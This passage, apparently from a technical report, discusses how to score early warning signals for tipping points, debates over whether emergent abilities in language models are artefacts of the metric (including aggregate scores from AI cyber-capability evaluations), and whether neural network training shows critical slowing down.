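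Boettiger and Hastings argue in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) that what looks like an early warning signal tends to appear before any unusually large excursion, even when the system then returns to its old state.

*Lack of Critical Slowing Down* reports that variability in financial markets rose before every known crash in its data, but also rose strongly seven times with no crash afterwards. Counting only the crashes would leave out those seven false alarms and make the signal's record look perfect.

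Interpreting a warning signal requires knowing how often it appears when no tipping point is approaching, and how likely a tipping point was in the first place. Rietkerk and colleagues illustrate this with their simple Atlantic model and an arbitrarily chosen upward trend (Kendall's τ of 0.3). They found this trend only 0.19 times as likely with a tipping point approaching as without one. They then supposed that experts thought having no tipping point was twice as likely as having one, which makes the prior odds 0.5. Multiplying the two numbers gives odds of about 0.096, or an 8.7 per cent probability that a tipping point is approaching.

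The same trend would have been statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, which a careless reader might have mistaken for a 95 per cent chance of tipping. The numbers in this example are invented and do not describe the real Atlantic. In practice, the hardest part is the prior odds, which are unknown for most systems.

### Scoring a warning

Du Plessis and colleagues argue that a warning needs a time limit, such as ten years, because a forecast that a system will tip at some unspecified time can never be proved wrong.

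Suppose an analyst tracks an indicator in 1,000 lakes, 20 of which will tip within ten years. An alarm sounds for any lake whose indicator crosses a chosen threshold. It sounds for 16 of the 20 lakes that tip, a true positive rate of 80 per cent, and for 98 of the 980 that do not, a false-alarm rate (also called the false positive rate) of 10 per cent. Even with these rates, only 16 of the 114 alarms, or 14 per cent, are right, because lakes that tip are rare.

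A more sensitive threshold catches more of the lakes that tip but also raises more false alarms. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) proposes plotting the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold, as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen tipping case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-tipping case. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. Du Plessis and colleagues warn that this area can mislead when tipping cases are much rarer than non-tipping ones.

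For a single threshold, they recommend informedness, which is the true positive rate minus the false-alarm rate, or 0.7 in the example. It is zero for guessing and for an alarm that always or never sounds. Accuracy can rank a useless alarm above a useful one, since an alarm that never sounds would be right about 98 per cent of the lakes, while the one in the example is right about 90 per cent. Informedness doesn't depend on how common tipping is, so it allows fair comparisons between methods, but it doesn't show that six out of seven alarms in the example are false.

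Some methods give a probability instead of an alarm. These forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, about 30 per cent of the systems given a 30 per cent chance of tipping do tip. But if 2 per cent of lakes tip, giving every lake a 2 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated and doesn't help identify which ones will. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for tipping, 0 for none), also takes into account how well the forecasts distinguish systems that tip from those that don't.

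Where to set the threshold depends on how bad a missed collapse is compared with a false alarm. If the lake managers act on all 114 alarms and the action always works, they save 16 lakes. This is worthwhile only if losing a lake is more than about seven times as bad as acting on one alarm. The warning must also come early enough. If a remedy takes three years and the alarm sounds one year ahead, the forecast counts as a success but comes too late to use.

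Reducing false alarms usually shortens the warning. *Early warning signals of recovery in complex systems* looked for signals that simulated cod stocks were about to recover from overfishing. Requiring a signal in at least two consecutive years limited false alarms to 7 per cent of the stocks that did not recover and still detected up to 83 per cent of those that did. But these repeated signals appeared closer to the recovery than single ones.

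Scoring a warning signal requires many cases with known outcomes, both with and without a shift. Researchers can easily produce such cases with small neural networks by repeating training runs. The Atlantic has only one history, and its outcome is unknown, so climate scientists have to score their methods mostly on simulations.

### Classifiers trained on simulated tipping

Several groups have also trained neural networks on simulated time series to distinguish those that tip from those that do not, hoping the networks will find patterns that variance and autocorrelation miss.

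In *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested variance, autocorrelation and a neural network as warning signals in a simplified model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, where tipping depends on chance as well as on a threshold. When fresh water entered the ocean quickly, over 200 years, only 21 per cent of otherwise identical runs collapsed. Their main test used a slower inflow, with 50,000 runs that collapsed and 50,000 that did not. At 200 years before the collapse, variance and autocorrelation predicted it no better than chance, while the neural network had some skill. By about 100 years before, the network's average probability of collapse for the runs that later collapsed was clearly above the range for the others.

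It was less accurate when the inflow rose fast, though training on a wider range of scenarios helped. The test was also easier than predicting a collapse in the real Atlantic, because Zhang and colleagues removed the trend from each run by subtracting the average of all the runs that did not collapse. An observer of the real Atlantic has no such average.

Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025), in *Echoes Before Collapse*, trained a classifier to detect flickering between two states and tested it on six simulated systems that were not in its training data. To check for false alarms, they included runs in which the noise temporarily grew stronger but the system came no closer to tipping. Variance rose both in these runs and in those approaching a tipping point, and in most systems it separated the two no better than guessing (area under the curve of about 0.5). The classifier separated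 them much better in all six systems.

On real data, the classifier detected flickering in the body temperatures of two dormice about to hibernate and in an Ethiopian climate record, but missed it in two other dormice. All five records contain flickering, so the test could not measure how often the classifier would raise a false alarm in nature.

O'Brien and colleagues did run such a test on the nine lakes, using two versions of EWSNet, a classifier trained on simulated tipping points. Only one version was trained on rescaled data. The table compares both with the most consistent conventional indicator, which extracts one slow pattern shared by several plankton series. Informedness is calculated from the other two columns.

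| Method and data | Share of tipping series caught | Share of other series correctly cleared | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWSNet, unscaled, monthly | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| EWSNet, unscaled, yearly | 0.88 | 0.06 | −0.06 |
| EWSNet, scaled, monthly | 0.12 | 0.77 | −0.11 |
| EWSNet, scaled, yearly | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Shared slow pattern, monthly | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Shared slow pattern, yearly | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

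One version of EWSNet gives a warning for nearly every lake and the other for hardly any, so neither distinguishes lakes that change abruptly from those that don't. O'Brien and colleagues did not tune EWSNet to lakes, although its developers advise doing so, and tuning might well have helped. But tuning requires a realistic simulation of the lake, and O'Brien and colleagues wonder whether a manager who had one would learn more from the simulation than from EWSNet.

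Du Plessis and colleagues see the same weakness in tipping classifiers generally. These classifiers often give longer notice than variance and autocorrelation do, but they are prone to false alarms on systems unlike their training data. Some output a probability of 1 well before the system tips, which is hard to interpret when outside conditions could still change direction.

### Forecasting from variance alone

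Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, uses the simplest statistic, variance, and examines the shape of its rise. Near a bifurcation, variance should grow at an increasing rate, in proportion to 1/(distance to the threshold)^γ, where γ is 1/2 for a fold and 1 for several other types, including the Hopf bifurcation. Masuda's method, TIPMOC, fits both this curve and a straight line to the variances measured so far, and repeats the comparison each time the external condition changes by a step. It issues a warning once the curve has fitted clearly better for three steps in a row, after a penalty for its extra adjustable constants. The forecast threshold is the point where the fitted curve becomes infinite.

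Masuda tested the method on simulations, with at most 50 variance values per run, each from 100 measurements. In seven set-ups with a real bifurcation, it detected 93 to 100 per cent of the approaching thresholds. It raised no false alarms in 100 runs of a system where only the noise grew, or in 100 runs of a pasture model whose settings allow no collapse. Kendall's τ fails badly on the system with growing noise, where it averaged 0.87, higher than in any of the systems that were about to tip.

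The growing-noise test is less demanding than it looks, because Masuda made the variance rise in a straight line, which is exactly the alternative that TIPMOC compares with its curve. Noise that grew at an accelerating rate might well produce a false warning.

Forecasts of the threshold's location were much less reliable. Masuda counted a forecast as close if it missed by no more than a tenth of the distance from the starting condition to the threshold. In the pasture model with a collapse, 91 per cent of forecasts were close, but in a predator-prey model only 21 per cent were. Forecasts made at early alarms tended to place the threshold too near. When successive disturbances resembled each other and Masuda treated unevenly spaced measurements as evenly spaced, the method still detected 99 per cent of the thresholds, but only 32 per cent of its forecasts were close.

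Masuda did not test TIPMOC on field data, because there is still little experimental evidence that variance near a real tipping point rises as the theory predicts.

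## Are abrupt abilities real or produced by the metric?

Some jumps in published scaling curves come from how researchers score the answers, while others remain when the scoring method changes. The difference matters because early warning signals depend on a system losing stability, and a network that keeps improving may never lose stability.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes the best-known case that the choice of metric makes gains in ability look abrupt. It splits the usual claim about emergence into sharpness, meaning that an ability goes from absent to present almost at once as models grow, and unpredictability, meaning that nobody can tell beforehand at what size this will happen.

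Abruptness and unpredictability don't have to go together. Water freezes abruptly, but anyone with a thermometer can predict it. An ability could also improve gradually, starting at a model size that nobody had predicted. Unpredictability is the bigger problem for people who want a warning.

### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer and colleagues argue from two premises to a conclusion:

1. As models grow, the probability of getting each token right improves smoothly.
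2. The score is a nonlinear function of that probability, so equal improvements in the model do not produce equal improvements in the score.
3. The score therefore creates the jump, and the model needs no sudden change of its own.

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 32 tokens long, and a model gets credit only for an exact match. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, the probability of an exact match is p³².

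| Accuracy per token | Exact matches | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.08% | 6.4 |
| 0.90 | 3% | 3.2 |
| 0.95 | 19% | 1.6 |
| 0.99 | 72% | 0.3 |
| 0.999 | 97% | 0.03 |

When accuracy per token rises from 0.90 to 0.99, exact matches rise from 3 to 72 per cent. The average number of wrong tokens falls in direct proportion to the improvement in accuracy, with no jump.

Small tests make the early part of the curve look flatter than it is. At an accuracy of 0.80 per token, the model gets about one answer in 1,260 right, so it will almost certainly score zero on a 100-question test. Gaps between model sizes have a similar effect at the other end of the curve.

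The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites a jump in three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. If every answer had three digits and the model produced them independently, its accuracy per digit would be about 22, 43 and 93 per cent, a gain of about 19 points per doubling of model size at first and 13 afterwards. Progress on single digits would then have been steady, even slowing a little, and much of the apparent leap would come from the wide gap between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

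Multiple-choice tests can create a jump in another way. A model usually earns a point if it assigns its highest probability to the right option. On a question with two options, raising that probability from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the score from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which uses the squared error of that probability, changes only from 0.26 to 0.24. The total score on a test with many such questions jumps only if the probability of the right option passes 0.5 on many of them at about the same model size.

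Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that token errors are not independent. If a model's errors cluster in a few bad answers, it gets more answers entirely right than the formula predicts. At the extreme, a model with 95 per cent accuracy per token could get 95 per cent of its answers entirely right and every token wrong in the rest. The table is therefore a poor guide to any particular model's score, though it shows how a jump can arise.

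A jump that comes entirely from scoring can still be hard to forecast, even where the formula holds, because a small error in predicted per-token accuracy produces a large error in the predicted exact-match score. If the forecast is 0.95 per token and the true value is within 0.01 of that, the share of correct answers could be anywhere from 14 to 27 per cent.

### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

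Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the argument on GPT-3's arithmetic. They had four sizes of the model, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they required an exact match, accuracy on answers of four or five digits showed the familiar jump. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to correct the answer. By this measure, performance improved smoothly with size.

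They also generated more questions to measure very low accuracies. All four models did better than chance. Their accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

Berti and colleagues object that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724. A model that answers 2,724 has only one wrong token but is off by 7,000. Edit distance gives it the same score as 9,725, which is off by 1. This is a good reason not to use edit distance to judge how well a model adds, but it matters less for testing whether the outputs changed suddenly, which is what Schaeffer and colleagues wanted to know. Still, a better digit score doesn't show what the model has learned. A model could get more final digits right by learning that they depend only on the final digits of the two numbers, without learning to carry.

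Berti and colleagues also criticise the graphs because some of the edit-distance curves are irregular and the graphs of accuracy with more questions use a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent look modest. A logarithmic axis is the right choice for checking whether accuracy was zero before the jump. But the difference between 10 and 100 per cent matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on the model's arithmetic, whichever axis is used.

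Many of the other models with claimed emergent abilities were private, so Schaeffer and colleagues turned to published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of at least 220 tasks. They reasoned that a real change in a model should show up under any reasonable metric. On a numerical index of suddenness, at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. They also used a list of emergent abilities compiled by hand by Jason Wei, who led the paper that defined the term. More than 92 per cent of the cases on it appeared under two metrics, exact match and the all-or-nothing score for multiple choice.

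The 92 per cent should be compared with the share of all BIG-Bench tasks that use those two metrics. If that share were also about nine in ten, the 92 per cent would not be evidence that the metrics produce abrupt abilities.

The index has problems too. It divides the difference between the highest and lowest scores by the typical change from one model size to the next. Berti and colleagues report that the threshold for emergence was 100, and they consider it too strict. In their example, four models score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent, which gives an index of only 8.5. They suggest that values between 20 and 100 might also qualify, but that would still exclude their own example. The index also depends heavily on how flat the curve is before the jump. Scores of 1, 1.5, 2 and 90 per cent would give 178.

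Schaeffer and colleagues ran a more direct check on the outputs of Google's LaMDA models. They picked tasks on which the all-or-nothing multiple-choice score jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. This is good evidence, but it covers very few tasks; Berti and colleagues count three.

Schaeffer and colleagues add that BIG-Bench is large enough to produce jumps by chance. With 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, there are about 88,000 combinations to search (they put the total at around a million, which looks like a mistake). A few of these would probably show a jump even if no ability had emerged abruptly.

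Finally, they deliberately created jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of any. They trained networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the photographs whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They produced similar jumps in networks trained to classify handwritten characters when they gave credit only for getting several images in a row right.

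These experiments show that the choice of metric alone can create a jump, but not how many of the reported jumps in language models came about this way. Schaeffer and colleagues say they are not ruling out real emergent abilities.

### Jumps that survive a finer score

If accuracy per token itself jumps, the first premise fails and rescoring will not smooth the curve. Berti and colleagues list several tasks on which Wei and colleagues found sharp improvements even when answers could earn partial credit. The tasks include identifying chemical elements, translating French into English and writing words in a phonetic alphabet.

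The translation example is weaker than it looks because its score, BLEU, can jump even though it gives partial credit. BLEU measures how many short runs of words a translation shares with a reference translation. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that it is highly nonlinear, since it multiplies the results for runs of one, two, three and four words. If no run of four words matches, the score is zero. Even a perfect three-word translation scores zero, because it contains no run of four.

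Other evidence suggests that some jumps are not produced by the metric. Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Du and colleagues (2024), who trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. On two large multiple-choice exams, the jumps remained when Du and colleagues used the Brier score or the probability given to the correct option. Performance stayed near chance until the loss on the training text fell below a certain value, and then rose. The loss predicted performance largely regardless of the model's size. If this holds for larger models, a developer who has seen one model cross the threshold can estimate when the next will, so such jumps would be sharp but at least partly predictable.

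Gu and colleagues (2025) found jumps in the loss itself, which a coarse score cannot explain. They trained models on web text mixed with a small share of invented biographies. Below a critical share, a model memorised essentially nothing from the biographies, even after encountering each fact thousands of times. They also found a threshold in model size. They attribute both thresholds to how training divides a network's limited capacity between the two kinds of text. Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that training runs that differ only in random seed can split into successes and failures, even under a continuous score.

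There is also a theoretical reason to expect some real thresholds. Wei and colleagues suggested that a task that takes a certain number of consecutive steps might need a network with at least about that many layers, because each layer can build only on the results of earlier ones. Induction heads are the clearest case, since ordinary single-layer networks cannot form them. Layers can only be added whole, so there is no smooth path between failing and succeeding.

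It is less clear how far this applies to large models. They have dozens of layers, and developers usually increase width and training data along with depth, so a curve plotted against total size cannot isolate the effect of depth. A language model can also write out intermediate steps and read them back, which partly removes the limit.

Even smooth improvement per token has to be fast to make a steep curve. For illustration, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss on each token, ℓ, shrinks as a power of the number of parameters, N:

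ℓ = (c/N)^k

Here c and k are positive constants. The probability of getting one token right is e^(−ℓ), so the probability of getting all L tokens of an answer right is e^(−Lℓ). For this to rise from 10 to 90 per cent, Lℓ must fall from 2.30 to 0.105, which means ℓ must fall by a factor of about 22 for every L. A longer answer therefore moves the rise to larger models but does not make it steeper on a logarithmic axis.

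The two largest GPT-3 models in the arithmetic test differ in size by a factor of 26. For accuracy to rise from 10 to 90 per cent between them, k would have to be about 0.95, meaning the loss on the answer falls almost in inverse proportion to the model's size. Loss on ordinary text falls far more slowly. The scoring argument can therefore account for the shape of the curve only if arithmetic improves rapidly, and it does not explain why arithmetic should improve so much faster than prediction in general.

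Overall loss is also an unreliable measure of progress on a particular task. Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and colleagues (2025) in which two models predicted text equally well on average but differed greatly in their abilities.

Sun and Wang (2025), according to the survey, analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks showed the classic pattern of a flat stretch followed by a sharp rise. This gives sceptics little evidence about whether any one family of models jumps, because the models differed in design and training. Different families can acquire the same ability at different sizes, as GPT-3 and LaMDA did with arithmetic, and averaging many such jumps produces a gentle slope.

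### When only the exact outcome counts

A jump that comes entirely from the metric may still be the jump that people care about. A program with one wrong character may not run, and a payment with one wrong digit in the account number may go to a stranger. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people want from a model. They knew of no study that tested whether human judgements of quality have similar thresholds.

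This objection is consistent with both premises, but it shows that a jump produced by the metric can still be important. A model can improve smoothly at every token and still become useful, or dangerous, over a narrow range of sizes. The word "mirage" encourages readers to conclude that nothing important happened, and it fits badly when the all-or-nothing metric records whether the program ran.

### Steps and completions in simulated cyberattacks

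Tests of hacking ability offer a current example, because they score the same attempts both finely, by steps completed, and coarsely, by whether the model finishes. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, also from Anthropic, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts.

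Mythos Preview was better by a little over a third when measured in steps, but when measured in completions, the same improvement appeared as an ability that no earlier model had shown.

A rough calculation can show whether steady progress alone could explain this. If every step is equally hard and an attempt ends at the first failure, the average number of steps completed determines the success rate per step. That rate determines how often the model should finish.

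| Model | Average steps (of 32) | Implied success per step | Implied completions | Actual completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 95.3% | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 97.6% | 46% | 3 of 10 |

An improvement of just over two percentage points per step would double the completion rate. Both models finished less often than the calculation implies, perhaps because some steps are much harder than others, although ten attempts are too few to rule out bad luck. A model that finishes one attempt in five will still fail ten times in a row about 11 per cent of the time. If the three completions had fallen at random among the twenty attempts, Mythos Preview would have had all three about one time in ten. The apparent change from "never" to "sometimes" could therefore reflect a modest improvement measured with only ten attempts per model.

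Whether a model completes a task also depends on how long testers let it work. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier checkpoint could not complete. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

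The finer measures were not entirely smooth either. AISI estimates the length of task that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above what that trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. It also could not measure precisely how far above the trend they were, because they solved nearly all of its longest tasks.

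It is unclear whether partial scores gave advance warning of the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to the two Astra models on AISI's harder network, Zero Energy. A count of completions can't settle this, because an attempt that stalled at the beginning and one that nearly succeeded both count as incomplete.

The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that Sol had the best result in a comparison on The Last Ones, the easier network, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. Doing well there therefore did not mean that a model could finish the harder network. On Irregular's graded hacking tests, Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. These results suggest that the change between the two models was not only an effect of counting completions, although each challenge is still pass or fail. But they required testing Astra, so they could not have provided a warning before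 it existed.

A completion rate also cannot show further improvement once it reaches 100 per cent. Both Astra models had perfect scores on Zero Energy, but Constantin reports that the median time to success fell from 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, and the median cost fell from $429 to $168.

### A stricter meaning of emergence

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) argues that curves of accuracy against model size cannot settle whether an ability is emergent. In the study of complex systems, emergence means that a system's parts organise so that a much shorter description can predict its behaviour. For example, engineers can use water's pressure and total mass to predict how it flows, without tracking each molecule. Emergence in this sense does not have to be abrupt.

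They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

- Adding more parts leads to a new internal organisation with a simpler description.
- The system changes rapidly into such an organisation, as in a phase transition.
- The system forms compressed internal representations and uses them.
- It finds new basic units for encoding regularities.
- What it learns on one task helps it with different ones.

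A jump in accuracy does not establish any of these. Krakauer and colleagues point out that a program that works only when complete will also improve abruptly when its last component is added, and they don't consider that emergence. They also doubt the comparison with physical phase transitions, because temperature is a single quantity that an experimenter can raise or lower, whereas "scale" combines a vast body of text with billions of interacting weights.

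Krakauer and colleagues' examples show how demanding the standard is. Researchers trained OthelloGPT, a network, only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, and it formed an internal representation of the board. This could count as emergence even though the network was not made larger. But another study described the supposed board model as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that the network relies on the board model. They are more persuaded by unpublished work on an image network, in which the structure of the weights changed qualitatively at the same point as a peak in the loss.

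Krakauer and colleagues criticised Berti and colleagues' survey for missing this idea. Berti and colleagues have since adopted it, and now say that most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list have not been tested against it.

For early warning, this standard is too strict, because a network could become dangerous abruptly without any tidy internal description. It is also slightly beside the point, because a network could reorganise gradually, which would count as emergence but involve no tipping point. The useful part of the argument is that evidence of a real transition has to come from inside the network. If the scores stay flat, a warning signal would have to come from there too.

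### What each answer implies for a warning

If the metric produced the jump, the network may not have passed any threshold, and there is no reason to expect it to recover more slowly from disturbances beforehand. It makes sense to extrapolate a finer score instead, such as the probability the network assigns to the correct answer. Researchers have begun to do this, and some also use the difficulty of individual questions. Such a forecast can still fall short, as AISI's broken trend shows.

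Metrics can create false warning signals as well as false jumps. Suppose a model's accuracy per token varies randomly by about one percentage point between checkpoints throughout training. Its exact-match score on the 32-token answer then varies by about 1.2 points when average accuracy per token is 0.90, and by about 6.5 points when it is 0.95. The score's standard deviation grows more than fivefold, as it might before a tipping point, even though the network's own fluctuations haven't changed. Chance in the choice of test questions adds to the effect, because it most affects scores near 50 per cent. It is therefore better to look for critical slowing down in the loss or inside the network, and to be suspicious of growing swings in a pass rate.

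If the jump is real, a warning is possible but far from certain. Some real thresholds, such as the step from one layer to two or the size threshold that Gu and colleagues found, appear only when separate networks are compared. No single network crosses such a threshold, so none becomes unstable before the jump.

Jumps within a single training run are better candidates for early warning signals. But an ability might appear when the last part of a circuit forms, or when random noise moves the weights to a new region, and neither has to involve critical slowing down. Critical slowing down also requires a stable state to return to, and it is not obvious that a network has one while training changes its weights at every step.

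## Does neural network training meet the conditions for slowing down?

A network in training can slow down as the theory describes only if something gradually destabilises a state it has settled into. Many abrupt gains in small networks happen instead because the network drifts away from an unstable starting point or jumps from one stable state to another. Neither process requires a restoring rate to fall to zero.

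The theory requires a stable state that slowly loses its stability, weak and simple noise, frequent measurements, and a slow, steady approach to the threshold. The requirement for frequent measurements is the easiest to meet, because training programs compute the loss at every step. It is much less certain that training meets the other conditions.

### Looking for a resting state

Gradient descent, the basic training method, changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, compares this to a marble sliding towards a minimum with so much friction that it never builds up speed. If the loss rises in every direction around the minimum, the weights return there after a disturbance. The rate of return equals the curvature of the loss, so the weights return quickly in directions where the loss curves sharply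 and slowly in directions where it curves gently.

A language model's loss is usually still falling when training stops, so at best its weights follow a moving equilibrium. Many networks also have directions in which nothing pulls the weights back. If the output depends only on the product of two weights, doubling one and halving the other leaves the output unchanged. Random pushes in that direction add up, so the variance keeps growing and the autocorrelation stays near 1 even when no transition is approaching.

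It is also hard to identify what in training corresponds to the slowly rising grazing rate. The architecture, the data source and the strength of weight decay often stay the same throughout a run. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, usually follows a schedule, but developers choose that schedule for other reasons. The best candidate may be the network's early layers. As they learn, they pass a clearer signal to later layers, which could gradually destabilise a state in which the later layers do not use it. But the early layers would have to change much more slowly than the later ones recover, and all the layers train at the same time.

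### A two-weight network that does slow down

The smallest useful example has two weights, a and b, whose product should match a target s. The target stands for the strength of a pattern in the data. With weight decay of strength λ, the loss is

½(s − ab)² + (λ/2)(a² + b²)

If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, and gradient descent in small steps gives

da/dt = (s − λ)a − a³

When s is below λ, weight decay holds the network at a = 0, so it learns nothing. Small disturbances die away at the rate α = λ − s. When s is above λ, a = 0 is unstable, and the network settles at a = +√(s − λ) or a = −√(s − λ). This is a pitchfork bifurcation, in which one resting state loses its stability and two new ones branch off from it.

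If s rises slowly from zero towards λ = 1 while the noise stays constant, the restoring rate falls to zero and the network slows down as the theory predicts.

| Signal s | Restoring rate α | Variance of a + b, relative to the start | Variance of a − b, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.53 |

The sum of the weights gives a strong warning, but their difference becomes steadier because disturbances to it decay at the rate λ + s. Someone monitoring the difference would conclude that the network was getting more stable.

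The variance of the loss doesn't help either. A displacement u in the slowing direction adds αu²/2 to the loss. The average of u² is σ²/(2α), so the average addition is σ²/4, whatever the value of α. As the valley flattens, the weights move further, but each unit of distance adds less to the loss, and the two effects cancel until the network is very close to the threshold. The loss does become more autocorrelated, but only one of the network's two directions slows down, so the autocorrelation of the loss rises only from about 0.14 to 0.42 over the range in the table when measured once per unit of time. In a network with 1,000 equally noisy directions of which only one slows down, it would rise by less than 0.001. Measuring the right internal quantity is therefore better than measuring the loss, but choosing that quantity may require knowing what the network is about to learn.

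The visible change comes some time after the threshold, because a is still tiny then and takes time to grow. If s rises by 0.001 per unit of time and a is about 0.001 at the crossing, the network takes roughly 120 more units of time to learn the pattern. That delay would give a monitor extra time if it had noticed the slowing before the threshold.

### Plateaus without slowing down

In ordinary training, neither s nor λ changes, so a pattern strong enough to learn has s above λ from the first step. The network then starts near an unstable state. A small starting value a₀ grows exponentially and becomes large after a time of about

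ln(1/a₀)/(s − λ)

With s − λ = 1 and a₀ = 0.001, this takes 6.9 units of time. The output then climbs from 10 to 90 per cent of its final value in 2.2 units, so the loss curve shows a plateau followed by a steep drop. The unstable state has no restoring rate that could fall to zero, and the growth rate stays at s − λ throughout the plateau.

Differences between runs grow before the drop. If one run starts at 0.001 and another at 0.002, the gap between them is about 140 times larger after 5 units of time, then closes once both runs have learned the pattern. A growing spread could therefore be a useful sign of coming change, but it isn't critical slowing down, so extrapolating a restoring rate to zero would give a meaningless date.

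The same equation describes a more realistic model. In *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, Mainali and Teixeira (2025) solved the training dynamics of a one-layer transformer that learns to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. They simplified the attention mechanism and assumed that the inputs and the rules share the same natural directions. Under these assumptions, the network learns each direction separately, along an S-shaped curve like that of the two-weight network. Learning a direction takes time roughly proportional to (1/v²) × log(1/starting value), where v is the variance of the inputs in that direction, so halving v makes it take about four times as long.

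Their simulations matched this solution, including the plateaus and drops as the network learned one direction after another. Saxe and colleagues earlier found the same stepwise learning in deep linear networks, which have several layers but only multiply and add. In both cases, the data fix the order and timing of the steps from the start, and no outside condition has to cross a threshold.

The hidden progress that Gopalani and Hu found during loss plateaus fits this picture. In their adding task, the network already got the first answer right during the plateau, because it only had to copy a number. When they gave a new network the attention weights from a finished run and trained the rest from scratch, the plateau disappeared. Doing the same with the other main layer, or with the part that represents the tokens, made little difference. This suggests that attention was the slow part, much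 like a small a₀ that takes time to grow. These experiments do not test whether the plateau was a stable state before the drop.

A plateau can also form just after a fold, where a resting state has vanished but movement is still slow. This slow region is called a "ghost". In the fold equation, where x changes at the rate x² + p, passing through it takes about π/√p units of time, or 31 units when p = 0.01. Farid cites work by Dinc and colleagues that traces abrupt learning in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to a ghost. If training begins past the fold, there is no approach to the fold to observe.

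### Continuous and discontinuous transitions

Physicists developed a theory of abrupt learning decades before large language models. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, assumed that training is partly random and so can produce a range of networks. A temperature sets how far this range extends beyond the networks with the lowest training loss. Seung and colleagues used this approach to classify learning curves, which show how error on new cases falls as the number of training examples grows, not over time within a run.

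Such a curve can fall smoothly or drop suddenly. *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas* (2017) compares two versions of the perceptron, a simple network that adds up weighted inputs and outputs yes or no. The error falls smoothly when the weights can take any value, but drops abruptly at a critical number of examples when each weight can take only one of two values. Exactly one setting of these two-valued weights matches the rule being learned, and the network cannot approach it by ever smaller adjustments.

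Training can be pictured as a landscape in which each valley is a type of solution, and its depth reflects both how well the solution fits the data and how many networks implement it. In a continuous transition, the bottom of the valley flattens and fluctuations grow, as in the two-weight network, before the solution moves gradually away from its old position. In a discontinuous transition, which physicists call first-order, a second valley forms elsewhere and deepens until it is lower than the first. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023) describes a transition of this kind. The first valley may keep its shape throughout, in which case autocorrelation and variance would give no warning.

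The most direct study of what this means for prediction is *Phase Transitions in Attention* by Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026). They trained one-layer networks on different amounts of data to copy information from the previous token, which is what the first half of an induction head does. Some networks used softmax attention, the kind most language models use, which turns attention scores into positive shares that add up to 1. These networks switched abruptly from attending to every token equally to copying once they had about 300 training sequences. Other networks used linear attention, which skips this conversion. They first learned to attend to every token, through a continuous transition, and then shifted gradually to copying.

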